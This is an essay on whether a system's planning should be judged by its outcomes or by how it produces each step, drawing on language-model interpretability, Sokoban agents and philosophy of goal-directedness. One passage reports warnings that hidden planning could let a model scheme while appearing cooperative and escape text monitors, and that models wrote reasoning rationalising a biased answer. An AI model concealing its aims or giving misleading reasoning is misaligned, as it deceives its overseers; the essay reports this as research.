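# Attributing planning to a system: by its outcomes or by its steps

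## Planning, its outcomes and its steps

Planning is choosing present steps based on the later states they lead to. A traveller who books the hotel before the flight because rooms are scarcer than seats is planning, and so is a chess player who gives up a pawn to open a file. It is harder to say whether animals, game-playing programs and language models plan, partly because researchers define the word differently. Some attribute planning to a system based on the outcome of its behaviour, while others want to know how the system produced each step.

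A rhyming couplet can look the same whether or not the model that wrote it planned the rhyme. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a Claude model that was given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The model may have represented "rabbit" internally before it began the second line, then written "like a starving" to lead up to that word. Or it may have produced one plausible word after another and settled on a rhyme only when it reached the end. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, by Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), calls this second process improvisation and reserves the term planning for writing toward a word chosen in advance. Anthropic's researchers expected improvisation but found planning. Nainani and colleagues gave the same first line to a much smaller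 model, which ended its line on "habit", and found no sign of planning in it.

### The basic terms

Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes around a grid until each is on a target square, illustrates most of the vocabulary. A state is the position of the player and all the boxes at one moment. A step, such as one move in Sokoban or one more word in a couplet, takes the system from one state to the next. The trajectory is the whole sequence of states from start to finish. The outcome is the final state, or a property that the final state regularly has, such as every box being on its target or the line rhyming. Many trajectories can share an outcome, since a player can often put the left box on its target either before or after the right one.

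A policy is a rule that gives, for each state, the next step or the probabilities of the possible next steps. "Keep your left hand on the wall" is a policy for getting out of a maze. The usual notation is π(a | s), the probability of taking step a in state s. Two systems can have the same policy but compute it differently. For example, one might look up each step in a stored table while the other works it out from scratch each time.

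Look-ahead is one way to work out a plan. Before taking a step, the system computes the later states it would lead to. In Sokoban, a player can push a box but not pull it, so a box in a corner stays there. A player who sees that one more push would put a box in a corner, and pushes a different box for that reason, has looked ahead.

Most language models are autoregressive. They produce a text one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one), each conditioned on all the earlier tokens, so that the probability of a whole text is a product:

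p(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The network computes each factor of this product in one forward pass, which is a single run from input to output. Given "His hunger was like a", a forward pass produces a probability for every token in the vocabulary, including "starving". The surrounding program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again. In policy terms, the state is the text so far and the step is the next token.

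### Reading a network and changing it

A forward pass contains only activations, the numbers each layer passes to the next. Researchers have two methods for testing whether a later word is represented in these activations, and confusing the two has caused a good deal of trouble.

A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a piece of information from a model's activations. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) recorded activations while language models completed a thousand couplets, and noted the last word of each completed line. They trained probes to recover that word from the activations at one position, such as the line break, then tested the probes on two hundred other couplets. If a probe succeeds on these, the activations at that position contain information about the word in a form a simple classifier can read.

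Finding information about future tokens in a network's activations does not show that the network uses it. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of its future tokens, yet counting in twos takes no plan. Ma and Rui raise a related worry about rhyme. The activations at the line break may contain information about the word just before it merely because the network attends to that word, even if no later computation uses that information.

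An intervention changes an activation and observes what changes in the output. For example, a researcher can replace the activations at the line break of one poem with those from a poem with a different rhyme, then let the network continue writing. If the new line ends on the new rhyme, the network was using the activations at the line break. Ma and Rui's probes could read the coming rhyme there in the largest model of each of three families, but swapping the activations redirected the rhyme substantially in only one model, Gemma-3-27B. The others still relied on the last word of the first line, which a system would also need if it were improvising the rhyme.

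Where an intervention is made matters as much as whether it succeeds, because pushing the network toward another word immediately before the end of the line will change the rhyme whether or not there was a plan. A failed intervention is even harder to interpret. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, looked for a rhyme plan at the line break in four small open models, did not find one, and reported it as "not recovered" rather than "refuted", because a plan could have taken a form that the instruments could not detect. A further test replaced the entire state at the line break, so it depended much less on knowing what form a plan takes. The rhyme still did not change, but only one of the four models rhymed reliably enough on the necessary prompts to be tested this way.

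### Two criteria

On the outcome criterion, a system plans if it reaches the same kind of result from many starting points and by many routes, and still reaches it when something blocks the usual route. The criterion can be applied to a crow, a child or a computer program without examining its internal workings. Its defenders need to explain why a marble, which comes to rest at the bottom of a bowl wherever one drops it, is not also planning.

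Under the step criterion, whether a system is planning depends on how it produces each step. Something inside the system must represent a later state, and that representation must help cause the present step. Hanna and Ameisen state a version of this for language models: the representation of a later word must cause the model to produce both that word and a context that fits it. In the carrot couplet, the "rabbit" representation would therefore have to help cause "like a starving" as well as cause "rabbit". The marble does not meet the criterion because nothing in it represents the bottom of the bowl. Applying the criterion requires a view about what counts as a representation and some means of finding one.

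Many definitions of planning in artificial intelligence require explicit deliberation with a model of the environment, typically by considering possible future situations. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) observed that these definitions emphasise the mechanism, explicit look-ahead, over the effect, foresight. Foresight in this sense is a property of behaviour, so a Sokoban agent that keeps its boxes out of corners shows foresight however it does so.

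They then asked whether a definition of planning should exclude a deep network that has learned from examples to emulate a planner almost perfectly. If the definition requires only foresight, it should not, because the network has nearly as much foresight as the planner it learned from. If the definition requires look-ahead, this description of the network does not settle the question. Training on a planner's choices pushes the network toward the planner's policy, but several different computations may produce that policy. The network may have learned to run something like a search of its own, or it may have learned many rules of thumb that give the same answers.

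Guez and colleagues took what they called a behaviourist approach, preferring a definition of planning that didn't depend on an agent's inner workings. They proposed that an agent that can plan should generalise relatively easily to new situations, learn from relatively little data, and do better when it has more time to think. Networks without any built-in planning machinery met these tests in Sokoban. The thinking-time test measures only levels solved, but it also bears on how the agent arrives at its steps, because extra time can improve play only if the agent does some useful computation during it.

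### What planning consists in, and what is evidence of it

Disputes between the two criteria often conflate what planning consists in with what would give us good reason to believe that a system plans. A constitutive criterion addresses the first question, and an evidential criterion addresses the second. For example, litmus paper turning red is excellent evidence of acid, but acidity does not consist in turning litmus paper red. A chemist can consistently explain acidity by hydrogen ions and test for it with litmus.

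The Turing test has had the same ambiguity for decades. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, Alan Turing thought the question of whether machines can think was too meaningless to deserve discussion, and turned to the more precise question of whether a digital computer could do well in an imitation game. The philosopher James Moor reads the test as a way of gathering evidence for intelligence in machines. *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test* contains the objection that Turing was also concerned with the nature of intelligence, which Moor's reading does not do justice to.

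For planning, one can hold a step criterion on the constitutive question and still use outcomes as evidence. The inference compares explanations. Let E be some observed success. E supports look-ahead to the extent that the ratio

P(E | the system looks ahead) / P(E | it does not)

is greater than 1. One solved Sokoban level does little for this ratio, because the system may have met the level before. A thousand solved levels that it has never met do more, since the possible layouts are far too many to memorise, although a good enough stock of learned rules of thumb remains a rival explanation. A rhyming line does almost nothing. English has plenty of rhymes, a model that improvises can find one on arrival, and so the ratio stays close to 1. Outcomes can therefore be strong evidence in one domain and nearly worthless in another, under one and the same view of what planning is.

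The literature on the Turing test contains a parallel. Critics of the test have imagined a machine that holds a conversation by using an enormous look-up table. Jack Copeland finds a reply in remarks Turing made in a 1952 broadcast: practical limits on storage mean that nobody could build such a machine, and if someone did, it would take years to answer. This is a good reply if the test is supposed to supply evidence of thinking, because it removes a rival explanation of success. It does not help with the constitutive question, which is whether such a machine would be thinking if it did exist.

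Someone who defines planning as reliably reaching a goal across varied circumstances can, without contradiction, also look inside the network for a look-ahead mechanism. Engineers can test only some circumstances, and finding such a mechanism would give them reason to expect success in the rest.

Authors do not always make clear which question they are answering. When Guez and colleagues ask whether a definition of planning should exclude the network that emulates a planner, the question is constitutive. When they speak of measuring planning through an agent's interactions, they could be addressing either what planning is or how to detect it. In their discussion, they conclude that their results suggest the networks learn an algorithm for approximate planning. This is a claim about mechanism, with behaviour as the evidence, and someone who thought planning was only behaviour would not have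 needed to make it.

### What depends on the answer

Whether a next-token predictor can plan at all depends on the choice of criterion. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) discuss an argument by Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues that a language model cannot reason in a principled way on its own. Principled reasoning takes longer on harder problems, but a language model takes constant time to produce each token, however hard the problem. Maar and colleagues accept that this argument applies naturally to planning that stays inside the network, but they reply that simpler, heuristic planning remains possible. People are poor planners in general and still plan ahead when they speak, and getting a line of verse to its rhyme takes little planning.

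The reply seems right as far as it goes. Constant time limits how much look-ahead fits into one forward pass, but it allows some, and later passes can use what earlier ones computed. Under the step criterion, how much of the available computation serves later tokens is then an empirical question. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports measurements of this kind on small artificial tasks. In a path-finding task, the computation preceding the output carried a comparatively high amount of information about later tokens, even in models trained only to predict the next token. This finding calls for the same caution as a successful probe. Under the outcome criterion, the sceptical argument implies a limit on which goals the model can reliably reach, and the model's internal workings are not relevant.

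The distinction also affects whether tests of behaviour can reveal planning that a model never writes out. Maar and colleagues call planning explicit when the plan is part of the model's output and implicit when it exists only in hidden activations. Hanna and Ameisen warn that implicit planning might let a model scheme, that is, pursue its own aims while appearing cooperative, without alerting the people or programs that monitor its text. Ma and Rui add that standard behavioural evaluations may systematically underestimate how much implicit planning models do. If outcomes define planning, implicit planning must affect behaviour in some situation, and an evaluation that misses it has covered too few situations. If steps define planning, two models could give identical answers on every test even though only one of them plans.

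The planning that researchers have so far observed as it happens is modest. Even the larger models that Hanna and Ameisen examined seldom planned far ahead when completing couplets, though at 14 billion parameters these models are small by commercial standards. But there is already some reason to doubt that a model's written reasoning shows the order in which it made its decisions. Maar and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers biased models toward a wrong answer, and the models often wrote reasoning that rationalised it. On their reading, the model must have been considering the answer before it wrote the reasoning, and it composed the reasoning to reach that answer.

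## Identifying planning by where a process ends up

The outcome criterion predates the computer. In *The Principles of Psychology*, a textbook first published in 1890, the psychologist William James (1918) wanted a way to tell intelligent behaviour from mechanical behaviour. His first example was iron filings, which fly to a nearby magnet. If a card covers the magnet's poles, the filings press against the card indefinitely instead of taking the short detour round its edge. Similarly, air bubbles rising through a pail of water lodge under the bottom of an inverted jar and stay there.

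Romeo also heads straight for Juliet when nothing is in his way, but if there is a wall between them, he climbs it or finds a way round. A frog under the inverted jar searches about, swims back down and comes up outside the rim. Romeo and the frog vary their paths to reach a fixed end, whereas the filings follow a fixed path that leads to the end only by accident.

James's criterion for mind was the pursuit of ends by a choice of means, and he found physiologists already relying on it. If an experimenter puts acid on the right knee of a headless frog, the right foot wipes it off. If the experimenter then amputates that foot, the frog will often use the left one. Pflüger and Lewes argued that a trigger mechanism would only have moved the stump. Goltz found that frogs without cerebral hemispheres could still escape from under a bell glass, and concluded that the hemispheres were not the only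 seat of intelligence.

The evidence in these cases is all about outcomes, but James's explanation of them is close to the step criterion. On his account, Romeo's end stays fixed because the idea of that end, before he reaches it, helps determine what he does. James also saw that well-suited outcomes could mislead. Blinking at a cinder, throwing out one's arms in a fall and running for a train are all appropriate responses, and an observer who sees only the movements may be unable to tell which were intended. Some of James's contemporaries concluded that even the lowest reflexes involve feeling, and others that consciousness contributes nothing even to voluntary acts.

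### Plasticity, persistence and the marble

In the mid-twentieth century, several philosophers tried to keep James's idea of a fixed end and varying means without requiring a mind. They drew on cybernetics, the study of control by feedback. According to Okasha's *Goal Attributions in Biology* (2022), one of them, Gerd Sommerhoff, wanted an account that would apply to people, living things without intentions, and machines. R. B. Braithwaite contributed the notion of plasticity, and Ernest Nagel paired it with persistence. A system is plastic with respect to an outcome if it can reach that outcome by different paths or from different starting points. It is persistent if, within limits, it adjusts when something threatens to prevent the outcome.

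Nagel's standard example is the water content of a mammal's blood, which stays at about 90 per cent. Bedau writes in *Goal-directed systems and the good* that the kidneys take water out of the blood and the muscles release water into it. When the animal drinks or sweats, both rates change in a way that restores the concentration.

Plasticity and persistence usually occur together, but a process can be plastic without being persistent. An artillery crew that works out a new angle for each position can hit the same target from many hills, so its fire is plastic. It is not persistent, because nothing corrects the shell if wind blows it off course after firing.

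Perturbation can also show which of several outcomes a system is directed at. Okasha discusses the philosopher Larry Wright's example of plankton that change depth over the course of a day. Light, oxygen and danger from predators may all vary together in the water, so watching where the plankton go does not reveal which of these they are tracking. An experimenter can vary the light alone with an artificial lamp, and the plankton respond to it. The behaviour may still have evolved for some other benefit that varies with light, which Okasha thinks is probably escape from predators.

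The best-known objection to this is the marble in the bowl. It is plastic, and it is also persistent, because it returns to the bottom if someone flicks it away. Bedau calls the search for a condition that excludes such cases the "equilibrium problem", because so many physical systems settle into an equilibrium and return to it after a disturbance. Nagel conceded that without a further condition, nearly every process would count as "goal-directed" and the label would no longer distinguish anything.

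Nagel's remedy, which he took from Sommerhoff, was to require that the variables governing the system be independent of one another. He did not make clear which variables he meant, and Bedau tries several readings. Requiring at least two independent governing variables excludes the marble and a simple pendulum, but it admits a pendulum on a rubber band whose length changes with the local temperature. Requiring two independent forces that restore the outcome, as the kidneys and muscles do, admits a pendulum with a steel bob hanging above a magnet, because gravity and magnetism both pull it back. Requiring those forces to work in coordination as well excludes the magnetic pendulum, but it also excludes the kidneys and muscles, since each responds only to the concentration of water in the blood.

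Nagel's last version required the system's own organisation, not just the laws of nature, to bring about the balance between disturbance and correction. He had in mind the governor of a steam engine, a pair of spinning arms that regulates the engine's speed. If an engineer unhooks it, the spread of the arms is no longer related to the engine's speed. Bedau replies with the example of a marble in a bowl. If someone smashes the bowl, the marble stops returning to the middle, so its balance also depended on how its system was put together.

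Bedau also rejects the proposal to give up on a purely physical condition and say that a converging system has a goal only if people take an interest in where it ends up. There are probably organisms that nobody will ever discover, and they still have goals, whereas a marble does not gain a goal because someone cares where it ends up. Bedau thinks the systems approach fails because it tries to do without values. Appealing to values may help with organs and organisms, but it seems less promising for planning, since people make careful plans for worthless ends.

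How serious a problem the marble is depends on which of the two questions from the previous section we are asking. Nagel was trying to describe what goal-directedness is. *Teleology*, a short book from Cambridge University Press, places him in a reductive tradition and attributes to him the view that goal-directed systems are an important class of complex systems that can be described in purely mechanical terms. For that project, a marble that passes the test is a counterexample. But one of Nagel's own arguments was about detection. The biologist Ernst Mayr held that a goal-directed process is one controlled by an internal program, and Nagel objected that we reliably judge which processes have goals even though we cannot observe the program. Okasha replies that this confuses what makes something goal-directed with how we can tell. If plasticity and persistence are only evidence, the marble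 is much less of a problem, because we already know that gravity and the shape of the bowl explain its behavior and have no reason to look for anything further when it passes the test.

### Optimising systems

Researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend, have returned to the same idea through the notion of optimisation. One much-discussed definition describes an optimising system by its configurations, where a configuration is a complete arrangement of the system at one moment. The system has a small set T of target configurations and a larger set B, the basin of attraction, which contains T. From any configuration in B, the system tends to move into T, even when something perturbs it along the way.

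The system is the whole physical arrangement, including whatever is doing the optimising. When builders put up a house, the system is the builders, their tools and food, the bricks and the blueprint. If someone knocks down a wall, the builders put it up again. Some computer programs also recover from interference. A program can find the square root of two by starting with a guess and repeatedly adjusting it to reduce an error. If someone overwrites the guess while the program is running, later adjustments still bring it to the same answer. In most programs, overwriting a variable partway through produces a wrong answer or a crash.

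A ball in a valley is an optimising system under this definition. B contains all the positions in the valley, and T contains the lowest point. The ball returns to the bottom if someone pushes it but not if someone turns it into a cube, so the system can recover from only a few kinds of perturbation. A system that includes a robot tasked with getting the ball to the bottom can recover from more, because the robot can lift the ball over a fence. Supporters of the definition therefore accept the ball alone as a weak case and treat optimisation as a matter of degree.

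A room with a heater and a thermostat set to 20 degrees in winter is a stronger case. T contains the configurations in which the room is close to 20 degrees, and B those from which the heater and the cold outside can bring it there. If someone opens a window for ten minutes, the room recovers. Unlike the ball, the thermostat can be given a new target by a very small change, such as a turn of the dial or a fault that makes the sensor read two degrees too low. To make the ball settle somewhere else, one would have to reshape the valley. This retargetability is a useful sign that part of the system represents the outcome, since changing that part changes the outcome and leaves everything else alone. But the thermostat switches the heater on or off by comparing the present temperature with the setting, without predicting what the room will be like in an hour.

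The requirement that the target set T be smaller than the basin B is meant to exclude cases like a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle but does nothing to bring it back once it is out. It also excludes some things that look like goals. A guard who only has to keep a chess position undisturbed, and would do nothing after a disturbance, has a target set as large as the basin. Someone who wants to travel as fast as possible has no target set, since there is always a higher speed. A ranking of configurations would describe that traveller's goal better than a division into targets and non-targets.

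Some critics regard the clause about perturbation as redundant. If a perturbation moves the system from one configuration in B to another, the rest of the definition already implies that the system will reach T, because it could have started from the new configuration. If the perturbation moves the system out of B, the definition implies nothing about what happens next. Without the clause, the definition describes an attractor, a standard notion in the mathematics of systems that change over time.

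The objection holds if B contains every configuration, including the contents of memory, from which the system succeeds, but not if B contains only the configurations in which someone might start the system. For example, a delivery robot might compute its whole route at the depot and then follow it without sensing its surroundings. It reaches the customer's door from any parking space, but misses if someone pushes it a metre sideways halfway there. After the push, its instructions no longer match its position. That mismatch never occurs at the depot, so varying the starting point would not reveal the weakness. Like the artillery crew, this robot has plasticity without persistence. It has still planned its route in the ordinary sense of the word, so a system can plan and fail a perturbation test.

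A related complaint is that some optimisation does not approach its answer gradually. A program can find the lowest point of a suitable curve by taking the derivative and solving an equation, and if someone overwrites a number halfway through, the answer will be wrong. Defenders can point out that the computer still passes through a sequence of physical configurations, but it is hard to find a basin among them that explains anything.

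Another objection concerns the choice of variables. A natural measure of how strongly a system optimises is the number of times it halves the set of possibilities:

strength = log₂( size of B / size of T )

Adding a hundred switches that are unconnected to the rest of the system and return to "off" after every step makes B 2¹⁰⁰ times as large but leaves T the same size, so the strength rises by 100. A program that only sets a variable to zero can therefore be an arbitrarily strong optimiser if the variable is long enough. The definition itself measures strength by how many kinds of perturbation the system survives, not by this formula, but each extra switch adds one of those too. The obvious remedy is to require the simplest adequate description of the system, but the result then depends on what counts as simple.

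The web page *Defining optimization*, which surveys the hard cases, reports that there is still no accepted formal definition. It counts attractors as optimisers but describes agents as the more interesting subclass. It also mentions a worry about trivial targets, since one can claim afterwards that a system was optimising for the exact result it produced. The page does not treat this worry as serious, but says a good definition should explain why it isn't.

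### When the end is easier to describe than the route

One way to deal with trivial targets is to consider how much description they need. Under a proposal from the same field, there is a goal representation when a compact specification of the outcome is easier to state than an equivalent set of constraints on the trajectories that lead to it. "Every box on a target" is a short specification of success in Sokoban. A list of all the move sequences that achieve it on a given level would be enormous, and the next level would need a new list.

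The proposal also explains when to expect goals. As the number of steps to an outcome grows, the possible trajectories multiply, and it becomes difficult to constrain them except by where they lead. A system that still has to succeed needs a way to get from this short specification of the outcome to its next step, and reasoning toward a goal is one way to do that. This is unnecessary in a small enough world. Noughts and crosses has so few positions that a player can play perfectly from fixed rules about the current board, without searching ahead. In larger worlds, fixed rules tend to do worse than search, unless search takes too much computation. Real systems with limited computation probably mix the two, using rules of thumb to choose promising intermediate states and search to reach them. Exactly when search becomes better than fixed rules is an open question.

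The proposal makes two separate claims. The first is that an observer can describe the behaviour more briefly by its outcome, and the second is that the system contains something corresponding to that brief description. A limit on memory gives a reason to infer the second from the first, because a system that cannot store all the trajectories has to produce them from something smaller. But that smaller thing need not be a representation of the outcome. For example, the shape of a bowl takes much less information to describe than all the paths a marble can take in it, but the bowl contains no representation of where the marble will stop.

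The philosopher Daniel Dennett spent much of his career studying this question from the observer's side. To take the intentional stance toward something is to treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. Dennett contrasted this with predicting from physics or from the thing's design. He was willing to take the stance even toward a thermostat, though it adds little there because the wiring diagram yields the same predictions. It adds much more with people. For example, a broker can order shares by telephone, in writing or by nodding at a colleague. A physicist could calculate all of these physically different movements and still miss that they were all orders to buy.

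In "Real Patterns" (1991), Dennett described what such a physicist would miss. On his account, a pattern is present in data if there is a more efficient description of the data than a list of every element, whether or not anyone has found that description. The description may allow some errors, so two observers can reasonably choose different patterns in the same data, one preferring a simple pattern with many exceptions and the other a complicated pattern with few. On this view, a goal is such a pattern in behaviour, and it can exist objectively without being a separate item inside the system.

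Laurent Orseau, Simon McGregor McGill and Shane Legg turned the idea into a calculation in "Agents and Devices", a paper of 2018. They described a system either as a device, by a mapping from its inputs to its outputs, or as an agent, by a function that it optimises. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each description from behaviour alone:

P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) · P(agent) / P(behaviour)

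P(behaviour | agent) is an average over possible goals, and P(behaviour | device) is an average over possible mappings. The paper illustrates the method with an object moving around a small grid. Whether the method classifies something as an agent depends on which hypotheses are included and what probabilities they are given beforehand, as reflected in the paper's subtitle, "A Relative Definition of Agency".

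### A walker on a grid

For example, a walker starts in the corner of a grid and makes 20 moves, each either right or up. There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible routes. Each ends in one of 21 cells, from (20, 0), reached by moving right every time, to (0, 20). Of these routes, 184,756 end at (10, 10).

Suppose an observer records several runs, all of which end at (10, 10) by different routes. Without any hypothesis about the walker, each run takes 20 bits to record, one for each move. An observer who says at the beginning that every run ends at (10, 10) has to name one cell out of 21, which costs log₂ 21 ≈ 4.4 bits, but pays this only once. After that, each record only has to pick out one route among 184,756, and this saves

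log₂ (1,048,576 / 184,756) ≈ 2.5 bits

per run. After n runs the net saving is about 2.5n − 4.4 bits. It is negative after one run, slightly positive after two, and about 20.7 bits after ten.

An observer can use the same figures to answer the question that Orseau and his colleagues posed. Suppose the observer initially gives equal probability to a walker that tosses a coin at each step and a walker that has one of the 21 cells as its goal, and that a walker with a goal is equally likely to take any route to it. One run ending at (10, 10) lowers the probability that the walker has a goal from 50 per cent to about 21 per cent, because a coin-tosser ends up in the middle cell more often than in any other. A second run ending there raises the probability to about 61 per cent, and after ten such runs the odds in favour of a goal are more than a million to one.

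The saving depends on the end cell. The table shows how many of a route's 20 bits that cell fixes and how many it leaves open.

| End cell | Routes to it | Bits saved per run | Bits left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 10) | 184,756 | 2.5 | 17.5 |
| (15, 5) | 15,504 | 6.1 | 13.9 |
| (18, 2) | 190 | 12.4 | 7.6 |
| (20, 0) | 1 | 20.0 | 0.0 |

A walker is very unlikely to end at (20, 0) every time by chance, but only one route leads there. "Reach the far corner" and "always go right" therefore predict the same moves, and no number of runs on this grid can distinguish them. The evidence that James found in Romeo requires both an outcome that chance would seldom produce and more than one way to reach it.

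The calculation also rules out trivial targets. If an observer waits for a single run to finish and then declares that its route was the goal, stating the goal takes 20 bits and saves 20 bits, so there is no net saving. An arbitrary collection of 184,756 routes with nothing in common would save the same 2.5 bits per run as the cell (10, 10), but identifying the collection would take about 700,000 bits, which would take about 280,000 runs to recover. The cell (10, 10) is a good candidate for a goal because it has a short name. This assumes a language in which cells have short names and arbitrary collections of routes do not, so the problem of choosing the variables remains in a milder form.

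A different rule, "alternate right and up, starting with right", also brings the walker to (10, 10). If the walker takes this route every time, the rule leaves nothing to record and saves 20 bits per run. Even if the observer initially thought the alternation rule a thousand times less likely than a goal, two identical alternating runs would bring the odds to about 700 million to one in favor of the rule. An observer who never noticed the alternation and wrote out the whole route once, for 20 bits, would still do better than one who named the end cell. But a single run that departs from the route refutes the strict rule. A version that allows for slips can survive an occasional departure, but it saves nothing if the routes are thoroughly mixed, because such routes disagree with it at half of the moves on average.

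So the goal description is better when the routes vary and the end does not. Even then, a description of the moves can work equally well, since "ten moves right and ten up, in any order" is as short as the name of the cell and picks out the same runs. But if the grid has locked doors, with keys in other cells, and the walker can move in all four directions, the name of the end cell stays the same length, while a rule about the moves alone has to account for every door and key. A later section derives a rule for choosing single steps that yields the same mixture of routes as fixing the end.

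In "Measuring Goal-Directedness" (2024), Matt MacDermott and colleagues proposed a measure that leaves out the penalty for naming the goal. They start with a utility function, which assigns a value to each outcome. For each level of expected utility, they take the most random policy that achieves it. The score is how much better the best of these policies predicts the system's choices than uniform guessing does. If the utility is 1 for ending at (10, 10) and 0 for ending elsewhere, a walker that always arrives there scores 2.5 bits per run, the same figure as before, whether its routes vary or it alternates right and up every time. The measure therefore shows how well a goal predicts the choices, but not whether a simpler rule predicts them better.

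Later work has applied a looser version of the idea to language models. Tom Everitt and colleagues (2025) estimated each model's capability from subtasks, then measured how much of that capability it used when given a goal. Most of the models fell short of full use. Looking only at whether a model reached the outcome would not reveal this gap, because a weak model that uses all of its capability can fail as often as a strong model that uses only part of it.

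### What convergence leaves out

A process that regularly reaches the same outcome by many routes is converging, but it can converge without the later state helping to determine the present step. A homing torpedo reaches a moving ship from many directions and recovers when a current pushes it aside. It needs only the sound arriving from the ship at each moment, and it steers toward where that sound is louder.

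Some philosophers have tried to add a condition on the path. *The Metaphysics of Spooky Teleology* (Kodaj, 2023) discusses a model that John Hawthorne and Daniel Nolan developed to make sense of Aristotle's idea that a stone seeks the centre of the Earth. Roughly, something is directed at an end if, at each moment, it follows a path that over the next short stretch takes it toward the end at least as fast as any other path open to it. Hawthorne and Nolan used short stretches because a stone dropped above a bucket falls into the bucket, although going round it would have brought the stone closer to the centre of the Earth.

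Kodaj's counterexample is an imaginary Moon Stone, which jumps almost the whole remaining distance to the Moon every five seconds and falls toward the Earth between jumps. While falling, it satisfies the condition for being directed at the centre of the Earth, yet if it has a goal at all, the goal is the Moon. The model was meant for stones, and it also fits James's filings, which move straight toward the magnet and stop at the card. But it does not fit his frog, which swims down, away from the air, to get out from under the jar. Over the next short stretch, the frog would have done better to stay where it was. Because the condition depends on immediate progress, it excludes the behaviour that made the frog look intelligent.

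Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, add different requirements. They treat goals as temporary attractors and require the system to begin an action in relation to the goal, compensate for disturbances while carrying it out, and end it in a meaningful way, for example by registering success or giving up coherently. The marble does none of this at the bottom of the bowl, where it just runs out of energy. A thermostat that switches off at 20 degrees comes closer. But a creature could meet all these requirements by following whatever signal is strongest at the moment.

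The frog example suggests adding a stricter requirement, that some early steps should lose reward that only the outcome makes up for. Suppose the walker on the grid earns one coin for every move right, pays one coin for every move up, and receives 30 coins for finishing at (10, 10). A walker that always takes the better-paid move goes right 20 times and finishes with 20 coins. One that finishes at (10, 10) earns ten coins and spends ten, so it has no net gain until it receives the 30. If it regularly ends up there, a preference for immediate reward cannot explain its behaviour. In the terms of the previous section, the early loss makes success less probable if the system is not looking ahead, and therefore better evidence that it is.

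The step has to leave the system itself worse off for a while. Moving away from the outcome is not enough, since even a marble does that: released high on one side of the bowl, it rolls past the bottom and climbs the other side. The frog is clearly worse off, because it needs air and is swimming away from it. It is less clear what would count as worse off for a language model. One possible sign is a word that is less probable than its alternatives given the preceding text, and that the model chose because it leads up to a rhyme. The model's own probabilities may not reveal such a word, because if the model is planning the rhyme, they already reflect the plan, and the preparatory word may be the most probable one. An observer would need some other way to estimate what the model would have written if it were not planning the rhyme.

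Plenty of planning would also fail the test, because planning doesn't require an early sacrifice. A traveller who books the hotel before the flight pays the same for both as one who books them in the other order. If two routes cost the same and only one leads to the station, a person who takes that route because it leads there has planned without giving anything up.

Giving up coins on the way to the prize is not sufficient for planning either. A walker that alternates right and up out of habit gives up the same ten coins as one that plans to reach the prize. Training could have produced this habit if a trainer rewarded whole runs by their final total and reinforced whatever moves occurred in the successful ones. Evolution can similarly establish early steps that are disadvantageous at the time. In either case, the eventual reward explains why the system has the habit, but nothing in the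 walker needs to represent cell (10, 10) when it moves up. The lost coins rule out a walker that always takes the better-paid move. To rule out one that has merely learned to give up coins, we would have to know what produces each move up and whether the walker would still make it if it had no prize to expect.

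## Identifying planning by what happens at each step

The step criterion classifies a walker by what produces each of its moves, so a walker that gives up coins because it expects a prize differs from one that gives them up out of habit. People who accept this criterion still disagree about how much has to happen inside a system before a step counts as planned.

### From information to choice

A driver on her way to an airport comes to a fork and turns left. She may know where the airport is but turn left out of habit, in which case that knowledge doesn't affect the turn. She may turn left because the airport is on that side, in which case she uses what she knows. She may also think through both roads and estimate how long each would take. The comparison selects her turn if she goes left because that road came out faster, but not if she would have gone left whatever the estimates were.

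Presence, use, comparison and selection are successively stricter requirements, and researchers differ on how many they demand. *Unlocking the Future* (2024) bases its main claim on presence alone. Probes could read a language model's future decisions from its middle and upper layers, though less accurately for decisions further ahead, and the paper presents this as proof of look-ahead planning. Hanna and Ameisen criticise two other studies for relying on presence alone. In one, Dong and colleagues probed models that were about to write stories and equated successful probing with planning. In the other, Pochinkov decoded the topic of a paragraph just before the model began it.

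Hanna and Ameisen require that a system use its plan, as do Nainani and colleagues. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) also require this in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, where they define a "causally represented plan" for game-playing networks. Under their definition, a simple probe must be able to read the future actions from the network's state, and changing that state must change the actions to match what the probe now reads.

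*Internal Planning in Language Models* describes good planners as "branch-aware", meaning that they keep several possible futures available and compare them before committing to one. The researchers compressed a model's activations into short codes and measured how much information the codes shared. They found that the activations contained information about correct answers other than the one the model gave. This shows that the alternatives were present, but not that the model was branch-aware, because it could represent two answers without comparing them.

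The strictest requirement is what Taufeeque and colleagues call search, in which the system generates several complete or partial plans, evaluates their predicted outcomes and selects the best. They found a causally represented plan in their network but little evidence of search. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) require an agent to form plans, evaluate them by their predicted consequences and let them influence its actions. An agent could meet this requirement by repairing a single plan without considering an alternative.

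Requiring a system to compare options seems too strict for planning in general. A person who thinks of one route to the station, sees that it leads there and takes it has planned the walk. But requiring only that a system use a representation of its goal may be too weak. A ship's autopilot can store a harbour's coordinates and steer toward them without working out where any course would lead. The coordinates represent the voyage's goal and affect every turn of the rudder, but the autopilot doesn't predict what follows from a step, so it will steer straight at a headland in its path. The definitions that require only the use of a representation don't explicitly require such a prediction.

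### Forward and backward planning

Hanna and Ameisen define latent planning for a model that has received n tokens and will later produce some token or concept t. The model engages in latent planning if it has an internal representation of t that meets two conditions. The first, forward planning, is that the representation causes the model to output t at position n + k, where k is greater than 1, so that at least one other token comes first. The second, backward planning, is that the representation also causes the model to output a context that licenses t, meaning one into which t fits.

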